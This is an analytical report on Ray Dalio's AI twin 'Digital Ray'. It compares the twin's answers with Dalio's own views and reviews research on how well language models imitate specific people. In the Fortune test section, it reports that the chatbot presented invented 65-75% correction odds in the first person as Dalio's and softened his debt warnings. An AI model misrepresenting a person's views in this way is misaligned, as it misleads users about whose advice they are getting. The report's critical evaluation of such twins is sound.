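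Checking replies by hand helps, and Dalio is the best judge of what he would say, but he can check only a sample. Suppose he and his helpers read 300 replies and find nothing invented. If the true rate of invention were 1%, they would still have about a 5% chance of that result (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so they could not confidently rule out a rate just below 1%. At 1%, about 1,000 of every 100,000 replies would contain something invented. The sample also has to resemble what the public asks. Because the model writes a new reply each time, a good answer to a question does not guarantee a good one when the question is asked again.

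In published tests of Digital Ray, one of Krasnova's portfolios added up to 110%, which is a clear error. Fortune's reporter got a more optimistic view of government debt than Dalio's own, a mismatch that an AI twin is supposed to avoid.

An AI twin can also misrepresent the person it imitates by saying something true. *CHARM* (2026) uses the term "character hallucination" for errors that include revealing knowledge the character should not have. In the example about leaving a job, the model might add a correct summary of the tax rules for new companies, whereas the real Dalio would probably send the user to an accountant. The user would then wrongly believe that Dalio had given her tax advice.

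Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested a simple form of this in 480 fictional scenes. Each scene contained something a character could not know, such as a remark in a language the character did not speak. Zhang changed only that fact in a second version, to subtract lucky guesses. In 11 open-weight models, characters used speech they could not understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and speech they could not hear 72 points more often. Most of the models could correctly state what the character had perceived, but still had the character use the hidden fact. Five of the six proprietary models rarely made this mistake, though changing the scene's layout and the character's description raised the rate in two of them to 13 and 21 points.

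Zhang found that leaving the hidden information out of the model's input stopped the leak. Developers of an AI twin of a living person can only partly do this. They can choose which documents to supply, but the model already learned about tax law, medicine and other people's economic theories in its original training.

They can tell it to use only Dalio's words, but this has drawbacks. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), instructions not to make things up brought most models close to perfect scores for avoiding invention, but ChatGPT-5-mini achieved this partly by answering "Not mentioned" when the information was in the text. Dalio has also never written about this user, with her two children and eight months of savings, so any advice that fits her has to go beyond his words. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) makes the general point that no set of data fully captures a person. A twin that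 never went beyond its sources would be a search engine for Dalio's books, and Krasnova's main complaint was that Digital Ray was already too much like one.

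## How closely do its answers match Dalio's own?

In October 2025 Fortune quoted Dalio as saying that Digital Ray's testers found it "about 95% as good as speaking with the real me" about life and work. He put it at about 80% for markets, investing, the economy, politics and geopolitics. He has not published the ratings behind either figure. Two journalists have since described their own tests, mostly about markets and the economy. In these tests, its general statements were often close to Dalio's, but its numbers and firm predictions were often hard to trace to him.

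### What the percentages measure

"As good as" describes quality, but some reports treated it as a measure of accuracy. Oninvest wrote that, according to Dalio, the AI twin reproduced his way of thinking "with high accuracy" and was "80% identical to the original" on markets. A conversation with Digital Ray can be nearly as good as one with Dalio even if it doesn't give his opinions. Someone with a difficult boss might rate it 9.5 out of 10 because it was patient and available at midnight, even if Dalio would have told her to quit and Digital Ray didn't.

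It is also unclear what the testers rated. With 200 testers, 95% could be an average score of 9.5 out of 10, or it could mean that 190 of them pressed a thumbs-up button. Both would measure how users felt. The figure would be much better evidence that the answers match Dalio's own if he and his helpers had approved 95% of a sample of replies, but he attributes the figures to users.

Dalio also hasn't said whether any of these users had ever spoken to him. A former Bridgewater colleague could compare the chatbot with Dalio himself, and a keen reader could compare it with his books, but anyone else could judge only whether the advice seemed wise. The testers were volunteers who filled in a form to use the chatbot, so they probably admired him already. Those who found it dull may have left without rating it. Both effects would raise the score, though nobody outside his team can say by how much.

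The 80% is also an average, so it doesn't show where the failures are. An AI twin could agree with Dalio on eight market topics out of ten and contradict him on the other two. If one of those two were government debt, a subject he has written a book about, most of his readers would consider it a poor copy.

### Fortune's hour-long test

For the Fortune article *I chatted to Ray Dalio’s AI doppelgänger*, Pringle (2025) tested Digital Ray for an hour, asking about AI shares, government debt, careers and how to become a billionaire.

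Digital Ray put the probability of a "meaningful correction" in AI shares by the end of 2026 at 65% to 75%. It compared the AI boom with the railroad craze of the 19th century and the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when shares fell after heavy investment failed to produce the expected income. It also mentioned "creative accounting" in off-balance-sheet investment vehicles. Fortune reported the forecast in its headline as a 75% chance that "the AI bubble bursts", which uses the top of the range and replaces a correction with something worse.

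Dalio also thought AI shares were in a bubble. The week before, he had told CNBC that this was not a reason to sell, and that investors should expect "very low returns" over the next ten years. Bove (2026), in *Ray Dalio says AI is in ‘the early stages of a bubble’*, adds that in a CNBC interview that November, Dalio put the euphoria at "about 80%" of its level before the crashes of 1929 and 2000. (This figure is unrelated to the 80% rating of his AI twin.) In early January he wrote on X that the boom was in the early stages of a bubble.

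The model's answer matched Dalio's view of the general danger, but his numbers described how inflated the market was and what it might return over a decade. Neither article quotes him giving odds on a correction by a particular date. Unless he did so elsewhere, the model made up the 65% to 75% odds and presented them in the first person as his. According to Pringle, the model also left out the nuances of Dalio's recent arguments. For example, Dalio advised against selling, but a user who saw only the forecast might well have sold.

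Dalio's later statements make the forecast look even less like his own. 凤凰网's *达利欧最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese write-up of a podcast interview broadcast on 30 July 2026, includes his advice that even professionals struggle to predict when a bubble will burst, and that ordinary people often lose money by trying to buy low and sell high. A faithful reply to Pringle might not have given odds for a date at all.

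Dalio's explanation of how bubbles end is also more distinctive than Digital Ray's. *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers the same interview, in which Dalio said that rising interest rates and a flood of newly issued shares prick bubbles. In his example, investors buy into an AI company at $100 and borrow against their paper wealth. When many of them need cash at once, they have to sell, and the price can drop to $25 while they still have to repay the loans. Digital Ray warned that AI companies might not earn enough, which Pringle recognized as a common worry on Wall Street. The interview took place eight months after her test, so this comparison is looser than the one with CNBC.

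### The disagreement about debt

The clearest mismatch in Pringle's test was about government debt. Dalio has repeatedly warned of an "economic heart attack", in which interest payments squeeze out other spending. Digital Ray answered that politicians would avert any debt crisis. When Pringle confronted it with Dalio's warnings, it said it had not ruled out a crisis, but called one "certainly not inevitable" and described the danger as higher interest costs and "reduced fiscal flexibility".

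Dalio might accept "not inevitable", since there would be little point in warning people about something nobody could prevent. Their main difference is over how governments behave under pressure. Digital Ray predicted that the debt "will likely compel some form of action" from the next administration, whatever its politics. In the July 2026 interview, according to 凤凰网, Dalio said that a government that can neither raise taxes nor cut benefits ends up in deadlock. His example was Britain, which he said had had six prime ministers in seven years because there was not enough money.

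Weak retrieval can't fully explain this error, because Pringle had put the relevant text into the conversation and the model still softened it. One plausible reason is that the underlying language model learned from a lot of cautious writing about public finances, and the instructions to answer as Dalio did not outweigh that training.

Oninvest's test two months later had a similar result. Krasnova asked for a table of countries that might face a major crisis, including the United States, China and a European country. The part of the reply she quotes lists political polarization and trade tensions as the main concerns for the United States, and mentions "fiscal sustainability" only as a problem for European Union countries. Dalio himself would very likely have included debt among America's troubles.

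Digital Ray's answers on AI and jobs were also milder than Dalio's. Oninvest had reported his concern that AI could enrich only the wealthiest and push millions of people out of their professions. Digital Ray warned Krasnova of "economic strain" if workers did not get enough help with retraining.

### Did the AI forecast come true?

AI shares did fall sharply before the end of 2026:

- **Late October.** Ehsan (2026), in *The Nasdaq 100 Briefly Fell Into a Correction*, reported that this index, which is full of technology companies, had briefly crossed the line. A correction usually means a fall of at least 10% from a recent high.
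- **Early November.** The S&P 500, a broader index of large US companies, fell 4.4% as AI shares sold off after the midterm elections, in which voters backed limits on data centers. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, put the Nasdaq in a correction by then.
- **20 November.** The Nasdaq Composite, a wider technology-heavy index, lost 5.3% in a day and closed at 22,618, according to CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout*. That erased its gains for the year. Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) added that the Nasdaq-100 had briefly been more than 20% below its high, the usual definition of a bear market.
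- **1 December.** AI shares had partly recovered. The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) reported that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had nearly halved in price from its record on 6 October and was now about 34% below it.
- **4 December.** The Nasdaq fell another 2.36% after a report that Nvidia was delaying its quarterly filing, as The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) recounted.

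This was a meaningful correction by any ordinary definition, and it came in time. The Korea Times attributed the fall mainly to doubts that AI would bring in enough profit to justify the spending, which was also the cause Digital Ray had given. The stronger version in Fortune's headline is much more doubtful, because Dalio's example of a collapse is a 75% drop in price, and Nvidia's shares had not fallen that far.

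One success is very weak evidence that Digital Ray can forecast. "Meaningful" and "AI-related" were vague enough to fit many outcomes, and volatile technology shares fall by 10% fairly often. Even a precise forecast that came true would be weak evidence. Suppose it was equally likely that the chatbot had real insight and a correction was 70% likely, or that it was guessing and the true chance was 50%. After the correction, the probability of real insight rises only from 50% to about 58% (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.5)). If anyone could have seen that a fall was 70% likely, the success is no evidence of special insight.

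Acting on the forecast would not necessarily have helped either. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) put the Nasdaq Composite at 24,800 on 1 December. Just before its big drop on 20 November, the index stood at 23,879 and was still up for the year, so the 1 December level was at least 3.8% above where it had started 2026. An investor who sold at New Year and stayed out would have missed that gain, though interest on the cash would have made up some or all of it. This outcome is closer to what Dalio told CNBC than to what a worried reader might have concluded from the forecast.

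The fall in AI shares can show only whether Digital Ray was right about the market, not whether Dalio would have given the same answer. A faithful copy would share his mistakes. In January 2026, according to Bove, Dalio thought the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would "most likely" lean toward low interest rates that year, which could inflate the AI bubble further. By December, much of Wall Street expected the Fed to resume raising rates. An AI twin that had correctly predicted higher rates would therefore have been a less faithful copy of Dalio.

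### Oninvest's two weeks of questions

Krasnova tested Digital Ray for two weeks and asked it more than 70 questions about portfolios alone. She began with questions about the news. When she asked about gold, which had just fallen by $1,000 in a few days, it answered with Dalio's "big cycles" theory of how economies rise and decline and gave very few specific numbers. When she asked about Kevin Warsh, Donald Trump's choice to lead the Federal Reserve, it found some information about him but then said that the economy is a complex machine and the head of the central bank is only one part of it.

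This sounds a lot like Dalio, who often calls the economy a machine. But he is usually willing to give an opinion too. In his January post, he discussed how the central bank might affect share prices and noted that gold had beaten the S&P 500 by 47% the year before. If someone asked him about a sudden fall in gold, he would probably explain the cycles but also give his view on gold.

Krasnova then tried structured requests, with mixed results. When she asked for a table of countries, Digital Ray explained why the question was badly framed and listed familiar problems. She did better when she asked for a major conflict between powers that market prices did not yet reflect. Digital Ray chose the technology rivalry between the United States and China and gave restrictions on AI chips as an example. It recommended dividing money between safe neutral countries, such as Singapore and the United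 Arab Emirates, and fast-growing ones, such as India and Vietnam.

It did not apply this advice consistently. The portfolio it gave Krasnova for a world splitting into American and Chinese blocs had 60% in the United States and China (30% each), 20% in India, and 20% in gold, other precious metals and bitcoin. She mentions no share for Singapore, the Emirates or Vietnam.

She concluded that Digital Ray was "more of an interactive encyclopedia" of Dalio's principles than a living analytical tool. She thought it suitable for testing one's ideas against his philosophy, which is roughly the "stress-test" he offered in April, but not for getting clear answers to specific questions. When she raised this criticism with Digital Ray, it replied that it is better to teach a man to fish than to give him one. Dalio might say the same, but so might almost anyone who had failed to answer 70 questions about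 portfolios, so the reply is weak evidence that Digital Ray answers as he would.

### Checking the portfolios

The portfolios are the most useful part of her test because their numbers can be compared with Dalio's. She asked for one for the "end of paradigm", when large government debts, money printing and geopolitical conflict mean the old investment rules no longer work, and another for a "stagflationary quagmire" with inflation above 7%.

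| | End of paradigm | Stagflation | What Dalio has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 20% | 20% | About 15% of a portfolio (October 2025) |
| Bitcoin | 10% | 10% | About 1% of his own assets (July 2026) |
| Cash | 20% | None | The worst investment over a long period (July 2026) |
| Shares | 30% | 20% | No comparable figure |
| Property, infrastructure and other alternatives | 30% | None | No comparable figure |
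| Commodities | None | 30% | No comparable figure |
| Inflation-linked bonds | None | 20% | No comparable figure |
| **Total** | **110%** | **100%** | |

The first portfolio's 30% in shares was split into 10% each for healthcare, consumer staples and technology, and with the bitcoin the portfolio adds up to 110%. Oninvest published a machine translation checked by a human editor. A translation error is possible but unlikely, because Krasnova remarks that the portfolio should have been full before the bitcoin, and later confirms the 30% in shares. The bitcoin could have been part of the 30% in alternatives, which would bring the total to 100%, but she had the original reply and counted it separately.

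One of Digital Ray's portfolios adds up to 110%, which Dalio presumably wouldn't recommend without mentioning a loan. This error is easy to spot, though, and might not have affected the other answers. The bitcoin share is a more serious mismatch. Scaling the portfolio down to 100% would still leave about 9% in bitcoin. Removing the bitcoin would fix the total and bring the portfolio closer to Dalio's, but the stagflation portfolio also has 10% in bitcoin and adds up correctly, so the addition error probably doesn't explain the bitcoin.

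According to 凤凰网, Dalio keeps only about 1% of his own assets in bitcoin because of regulatory risk and doubts about the technology. 董's *达利欧重大判断*, another Chinese account of the July interview, reports that he prefers gold bars. Digital Ray sounded similarly wary when it told Krasnova that bitcoin was volatile and lacked intrinsic value, but it then gave bitcoin ten times Dalio's share.

Digital Ray's answers on gold are much closer to Dalio's own. According to Shibu, Dalio told the Greenwich Economic Forum in October 2025 that "something like 15%" was a sensible long-term share for gold, because it does well when the usual investments fall. Krasnova's scenarios described such times, so 20% could easily be what he would say. For a ten-year fall in the dollar, Digital Ray put 25% in gold, which is also reasonable given his argument.

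The 20% in cash for the "end of paradigm" scenario is harder to judge. Dalio calls cash the worst long-run investment because inflation erodes its value, but he also includes some in a diversified portfolio. Digital Ray recommended it as a cushion against market shocks. In the stagflation portfolio, it replaced cash with inflation-linked bonds, which fits Dalio's reasoning well. But the "end of paradigm" scenario also includes money printing, so he might have objected to holding that much cash there.

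None of Dalio's figures is an exact answer to Krasnova's questions. The 15% is general advice for ordinary conditions, the 1% is what he holds himself as a billionaire, and he made two of the three statements in the table months after her test. He may also recommend that other people hold a larger share in bitcoin than he does. A proper comparison would require asking Dalio and his AI twin separately about the same scenarios.

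### Dalio's answer about markets

Dalio had already said that Digital Ray was weaker on markets. According to Fortune, he told followers in October 2025 that he was still training it on them and expected the 80% to rise. The tests concentrated on the part he considered unfinished, so it would be unfair to use the faulty portfolio as evidence against his claim about life and work.

His explanation is less convincing for debt. He had published warnings about debt for years, and his books were among the training materials. More training should improve the chatbot's answers on gold products or bond markets, but reproducing his concern about government borrowing should not have required much training. He had also already rated the market side at 80% when he gave this explanation, so it can't excuse every failure to reach that level.

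Dalio also wants his AI twin to surpass him, which could eventually conflict with making it answer as he would. Krasnova quotes his expectation that it will become "smarter and faster than the original". If it does, some of its best answers will be ones he would not have given. His team now checks replies by asking whether he would say the same thing, and by that test those better answers would be errors.

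### Life and work, the least tested part

Dalio's strongest claim is about life and work, but the published tests barely cover those subjects. Pringle quotes only two pieces of advice. Digital Ray's advice on becoming a billionaire was to think for yourself about what you want, what is true and what to do about it, then find the one big obstacle in your way. Both points closely follow rules in *Principles: Life & Work*. It recommended "the ability to adapt and learn continuously" to young people entering the job market.

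The career advice closely matches Dalio's own. 凤凰网 reports that in the July 2026 interview, Dalio said the most successful people of the future would be the most adaptable, not the cleverest, and that young people should not expect to live off one trade. But most chatbots and career counselors would also tell a young person to keep learning. The billionaire advice is better evidence that the system resembles Dalio because it is recognizably his, though it mainly shows that the system can find and repeat his published rules. A harder test would be a question on which his view is unusual, such as whether to criticize a nervous new colleague in front of the whole team.

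No detailed hands-on account of the version Dalio promoted in April 2026 seems to have been published. IBTimes UK quoted an early user at the time, Ivan Salin, who found the experience "personal and impactful" but did not describe comparing any answer with Dalio's. Dalio (2026) gave no new ratings in his post of 30 April. The model may be much better by now, particularly on markets, but the 95% figure is still based on testers' ratings that nobody outside his team has seen.

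## How well can a language model imitate one particular person?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of Digital Ray, but researchers have tested AI twins of many other people, including a philosopher, a chief executive and thousands of survey volunteers. The twins often fooled strangers. People who knew the real person or their work usually did better but still made many mistakes. A person's opinions and choices have been harder to copy than their writing style.

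### A model of Daniel Dennett

The nearest precedent for a twin of Dalio is a model of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who also published a distinctive set of ideas over several decades. Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles (*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, 2023). They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, and collected four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best ones. Participants tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

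Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his own answer 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% that the researchers had predicted. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants could barely tell the model's answers from a human philosopher's.

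The four machine answers together drew 49% of the experts' choices, or about 12% each, so the experts picked Dennett's own answer roughly four times as often as a typical imitation. The experiment tested only whether an answer sounded like Dennett, not whether he agreed with it. GPT-3 was a weak model by today's standards, though, and a current one would probably fool more of the experts.

*The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024) describes a similar experiment, in which a company's employees tried to tell their chief executive's answers from those of an AI trained on his earlier messages. The employees correctly identified the AI's answers 59% of the time. They also rated an answer as less helpful if they believed it came from an AI, whether or not it did. Digital Ray's testers knew they were talking to a machine, which may have lowered the ratings behind Dalio's percentages.

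### How often the answers match

Surveys let researchers compare a twin's answers with the real person's, question by question. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The same people filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about subjects such as politics, religion and family. The researchers then gave each interview to a language model, told it to answer the survey as that person, and counted how often its answers matched the person's own.

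Even a perfect twin would miss some answers, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Researchers therefore ask the same people again, after two weeks in this study, and divide the share of answers the twin matches by the share the person repeats. If a twin matches 70% of someone's answers and the person repeats 80% of them, the adjusted score is 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875. The first version of this study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is an adjusted score, which is easy to mistake for the share of answers the model got right.

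Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model:

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

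The method in the first row uses no AI and no knowledge of the person, yet its adjusted score is 0.75. A reader who saw only that score might think the method had captured three-quarters of a personality. The interview raises the share of matching answers by ten percentage points over always giving the most common answer.

A small part of the interview was enough to produce much of that gain. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, the model still matched 67.1% of the answers. It matched 68.7% when they replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, so the content of the interviews mattered far more than the wording.

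### What correlation adds

Suppose two people rate how strongly they feel a lack of control on a scale from 1 to 7, and answer 2 and 4. A model that answers 3 for both has an average error of one point. Two AI twins that answer 3 and 5 have the same average error, but their answers show which person feels less in control. Correlation across people captures this difference because it measures whether people who give higher answers also have twins that give higher answers. It is 1 if the two sets of answers rise together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

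The largest study to report both measures, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), used *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025), a public dataset for making twins. The dataset has the answers of 2,058 Americans to about 500 questions, which took each person an average of 2.42 hours over four rounds. Twins made from it had an adjusted score of 88% in an early test. Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

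Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so answering 6 when the person had answered 5 on a seven-point scale scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. The same language model, told nothing about the person, scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The hours of questions had therefore added 0.014. The correlation across people was 0.20 for the twins and 0.08 for the model told nothing. This was better evidence that the twins had learned something individual, but the correlation was still low, and the twins' answers accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not help much.

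The twins' answers were also closer to the uninformed model's than to those of the people they were copying. In effect, the personal information moved the model in the right direction but not far enough. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where many models had a low average error only because they stayed near the population's usual scores.

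Park and colleagues got a better result with Claude Opus 5.5. Their best twins agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a model told nothing about the person 64% of the time. The newer model may explain part of the difference, and the questions probably matter too. Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes from other attitudes, while Peng and colleagues often asked about situations the twins' source material did not cover.

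### Attitudes are easier than decisions

Park and colleagues also had people play five games for real money, in which they decided how much to share with or entrust to someone else. Twins given survey answers and a two-hour interview about the person's life were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, so the interviews did not help the model predict what people would do with money. When people played the games a second time, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21.

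*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) suggests why. In this study, 46 adults each gave an hour-long interview and then answered 25 questions about dilemmas. For 85% of the model's mistakes, an auditor found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviews brought out people's traits, but not the rules they used to decide.

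Dalio should be easier to copy in this respect, since he has spent decades writing down such rules. But the rules leave room for judgment. A principle about listening to people with good records can conflict with one about thinking for yourself, and his books don't always show which he would follow. And if Copeland is right about the guesswork, Dalio did not always follow the rules himself.

### One person, ten years of messages

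Two studies from 2026 each used about ten years of one person's private messages to imitate them, and both included judges who knew that person. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a small open model to make several twins of a volunteer, then mixed the twins' replies with the volunteer's own. Seven acquaintances and five strangers ranked the replies by how likely they were to be real. The strangers ranked some of the imitations above the real replies, but the acquaintances ranked the real replies first more often than they did any imitation.

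Most of Digital Ray's users have never met Dalio, so they are in the same position as the strangers in the study. The twins that combined fine-tuning with stored messages did best, because fine-tuning helped with everyday style and the stored messages helped with opinions.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested a twin of the lead author in live conversation in *Who are you?*. The twin used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, with his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. His friends chatted by text with two unnamed partners for up to ten minutes, then said which one was him. They chose the twin over another friend pretending to be him in 7 of 10 rounds, and correctly chose him in 13 of the 20 rounds in which he took part.

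Neither result is far enough from an even split to rule out luck. People also found the task hard without AI, picking the right friend in only 17 of 30 games in an earlier stage of the study. The set topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, gave them little personal material to judge by. In the 20 rounds against his twin, the author was answering two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself.

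The friends' reasons are more informative than the scores. They noticed too many emojis, a greeting that the twin used three times, and replies that summarized everything at once. One friend called the twin incompetent and became suspicious when it did not object, because the real man would have pushed back. Failing to push back would be a serious fault in a twin of Dalio, who built a company around open criticism.

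Ten minutes may also be too short to reveal some faults. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms in 1,370 conversations of 18 turns each. The models' descriptions of themselves stayed the same throughout, but the assigned behavior tended to fade, according to observer ratings. These characters were invented, so the rate of fading may not apply to Digital Ray. But the finding does mean that asking an AI twin about its own views every few minutes is a poor check on whether it still behaves like the original.

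### What carries over to a famous author

Most of these studies imitated private people, about whom the model had no information until researchers supplied it. Dalio is different because the underlying model was probably trained on his books, along with years of articles and interviews. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,000 public figures, and its results are the best guide to how much extra material helps in such cases. The researchers tested the model on each person's most recent interviews and gave it material only from older ones.

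The simplest twin was GPT-4.1 given the person's name and an instruction to answer as that person would. For the 100 people with the most interviews, it got 85.9% of multiple-choice questions about them right. Adding 1,000 of the person's earlier answers raised this to 89.3%. The extra material also made the twin contradict known facts about the person less often. Such contradictions fell from 19.9% of its answers to 12.4% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, and from 7.1% to 5.7% when GPT-4o was.

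A large collection of interviews gave a real but fairly small advantage over giving the model only the person's name. Dalio's team may get a larger advantage because it can use unpublished material and his corrections. But the advantage may also be smaller, because he is so well documented that a general model already has much of what the team would add.

The interview questions were still easier than many that Digital Ray gets. About 61% were about the person's life story and career, and another 28% were about motives and values. When a user asks about a bank that failed this morning, the model has to work out what Dalio would think of facts he has never discussed. None of the survey studies tested that either. The new situations in Peng and colleagues' study are a partial substitute, and the twins did poorly on them.

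Adding more of Dalio's old material may not help Digital Ray imitate him much better. In Guo and colleagues' study, adding older messages made the twin's replies more similar to the volunteer's, but the improvement stopped at about eight years' worth. Material from further back may still help in Dalio's case, because his principles have probably changed less than a person's texting habits.

The two measures also need some adjustment. A person who changes an answer about religion within two weeks is probably being inconsistent, but Dalio might change his view of gold in that time for a good reason. Correlation across people can't be calculated for a single person. The equivalent for Dalio is to check whether Digital Ray's answers are closer to his than a general model's are.

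### A fair test for Digital Ray

A fair test would have Dalio, Digital Ray and a general model answer the same new questions separately. It could work like this:

1. Outsiders write 100 questions about life and work and another 100 about markets, the economy and politics. Some concern events of that week, and some concern subjects on which Dalio disagrees with most experts.
2. Dalio answers alone. At three minutes a question, this takes him ten hours. His team keeps the answers out of Digital Ray's sources until the test is over. A few days later, he answers some of the questions again, to show how consistent he is.
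3. Digital Ray and the general model answer the questions on the same day as Dalio, with the same access to news. The general model's only special instruction is to answer as Ray Dalio would. Some questions include a follow-up that challenges the first reply.
4. An editor removes greetings and links and makes the answers similar in length, without changing what they recommend.
5. One group of Dalio's former colleagues sees the three unlabeled answers and picks his. Another group sees his answer, labeled as his, and decides which of the two unlabeled machine answers is closer to it in substance.
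6. The researchers publish the results for each subject separately, so that good career advice can't hide poor answers about debt.

The second group's judgment matters more, because style could sway the first group. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models reason like famous investors, lists "economic machine", "debt cycle" and "cash is trash" among the phrases typical of Dalio, and all three are easy to imitate.

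A test with few questions could easily miss a useful advantage. With 100 questions on a subject, Digital Ray would have to be closer to Dalio on at least 61 for luck to be an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard. With 25 questions, it would need 18, or 72%.

### Why the general model is the comparison that matters

Dalio has said that general models, unlike Digital Ray, offer only general thoughts. That is a fair description of a chatbot that hasn't been asked to imitate him, but users can type "answer as Ray Dalio would" into any chatbot. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this short instruction is enough for a model to imitate a public figure fairly well.

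Suppose Dalio repeats 90% of his answers, Digital Ray matches 81% of them and the general model matches 77%. Digital Ray's adjusted score is then 0.90, and the general model's is about 0.86. Digital Ray matches only four percentage points more of Dalio's answers than the general model does. That gain might be worth having if it came on the subjects users care about most, but it is much smaller than a score of 0.90 suggests.

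Ideally, the researchers would compare Digital Ray with two general models. One would be the model Digital Ray runs on, without Dalio's added material, to show what his books, corrections and private records contribute. The other would be the best model available to the public. If that model beat Digital Ray, the cause might be that Digital Ray runs on an older model. Dalio's team could replace it, but until then users would have a good reason to use the public model instead.

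An easier test would follow Li and colleagues and use Dalio's interviews. After he records one, but before it airs, his team could put the interviewer's questions to Digital Ray and a general model, then have outside judges compare their answers with his. This would take no extra time from Dalio. But interviewers tend to ask him about debt and gold, so the test would provide little evidence of how well Digital Ray imitates his advice on life and work.

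## Can consulting an AI twin improve decisions or replace a human adviser?

No published study measures the decisions of people who use Digital Ray, so the best evidence comes from experiments with general chatbots. These show that AI advice can help, particularly when it gives people accurate information they lacked. But people also accept wrong answers too readily, and those who most need help sometimes benefit least. A chatbot can do part of a coach's job, but there is much less evidence that it can replace a financial adviser.

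### Dalio's case for an AI partner

Fear, pride and blind spots lead people to make bad decisions. An investor who has just lost money may sell at the worst moment, and a manager may overlook a friend's faults. A rule written on a calm day protects against this, and a computer can apply it to more information than any person could take in. But whoever wrote the rule has blind spots too, and conditions change, so Dalio wants the person and the machine to check each other and catch mistakes that either would miss alone.

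At a closed online meeting in 2026, Oninvest reported, Dalio said that people still need their own insights and beliefs but should have a trusted AI partner question those ideas. He advised them to use language models for discussion, not for ready-made answers, and to look for the causes behind events. He warned that people who only want to be told what to do may not end up where they want to go.

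Dalio was more relaxed about this a year earlier. In his 2025 book on national debt, he predicted that people would soon be "going to computers to get our instructions on what to do", because computers would give better guidance more quickly. He presents the change as mostly good news in the book, though he may have meant that passage as a forecast and his later comments as a warning.

The case for arguing with AI is the stronger of the two. It includes three claims that experiments can test: a machine is free of human biases, people use its advice well, and being challenged improves their decisions.

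### Is a language model less biased than a person?

Neither Bridgewater's trading algorithms nor language models can panic, but language models learned from human writing and have picked up some human mistakes. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested models' short-term forecasts based on the past returns of individual shares. Such returns tend to reverse, so a share that has just done unusually well often does a little worse next, but the models forecast that the trend would continue. Their forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow.

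The models made these errors even though they could explain the psychology behind them, according to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green. Better prompts only modestly reduced their tendency to follow past returns. So an AI twin told to be skeptical of rising prices may still produce an optimistic forecast.

Users may pick up an AI's optimism. In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) described an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Participants looked at a recent price chart and privately forecast the price one month ahead (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). Some then consulted ChatGPT, while others talked to their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their new forecasts were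 less accurate than their original ones. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate.

The accuracy result is weak evidence because it concerns one share, and optimism about Nvidia would have looked accurate in a month when it soared. The overconfidence is more worrying. Dalio could point out that the peers did what he wants an AI partner to do, since they presumably disagreed with one another.

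### Who gains from AI advice?

The most realistic test was a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, which Otis, Clarke and colleagues describe in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The entrepreneurs' businesses included farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School. The researchers randomly chose who got a GPT-4 business assistant, then compared revenues and profits.

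The assistant had no detectable effect on average. But it made entrepreneurs who were doing badly at the start do nearly 10% worse, while those who were doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they seem to have acted on different suggestions. For example, a struggling café owner given five suggestions might cut prices, which is easy but loses money immediately, while a more capable owner might choose the one that suits the neighborhood.

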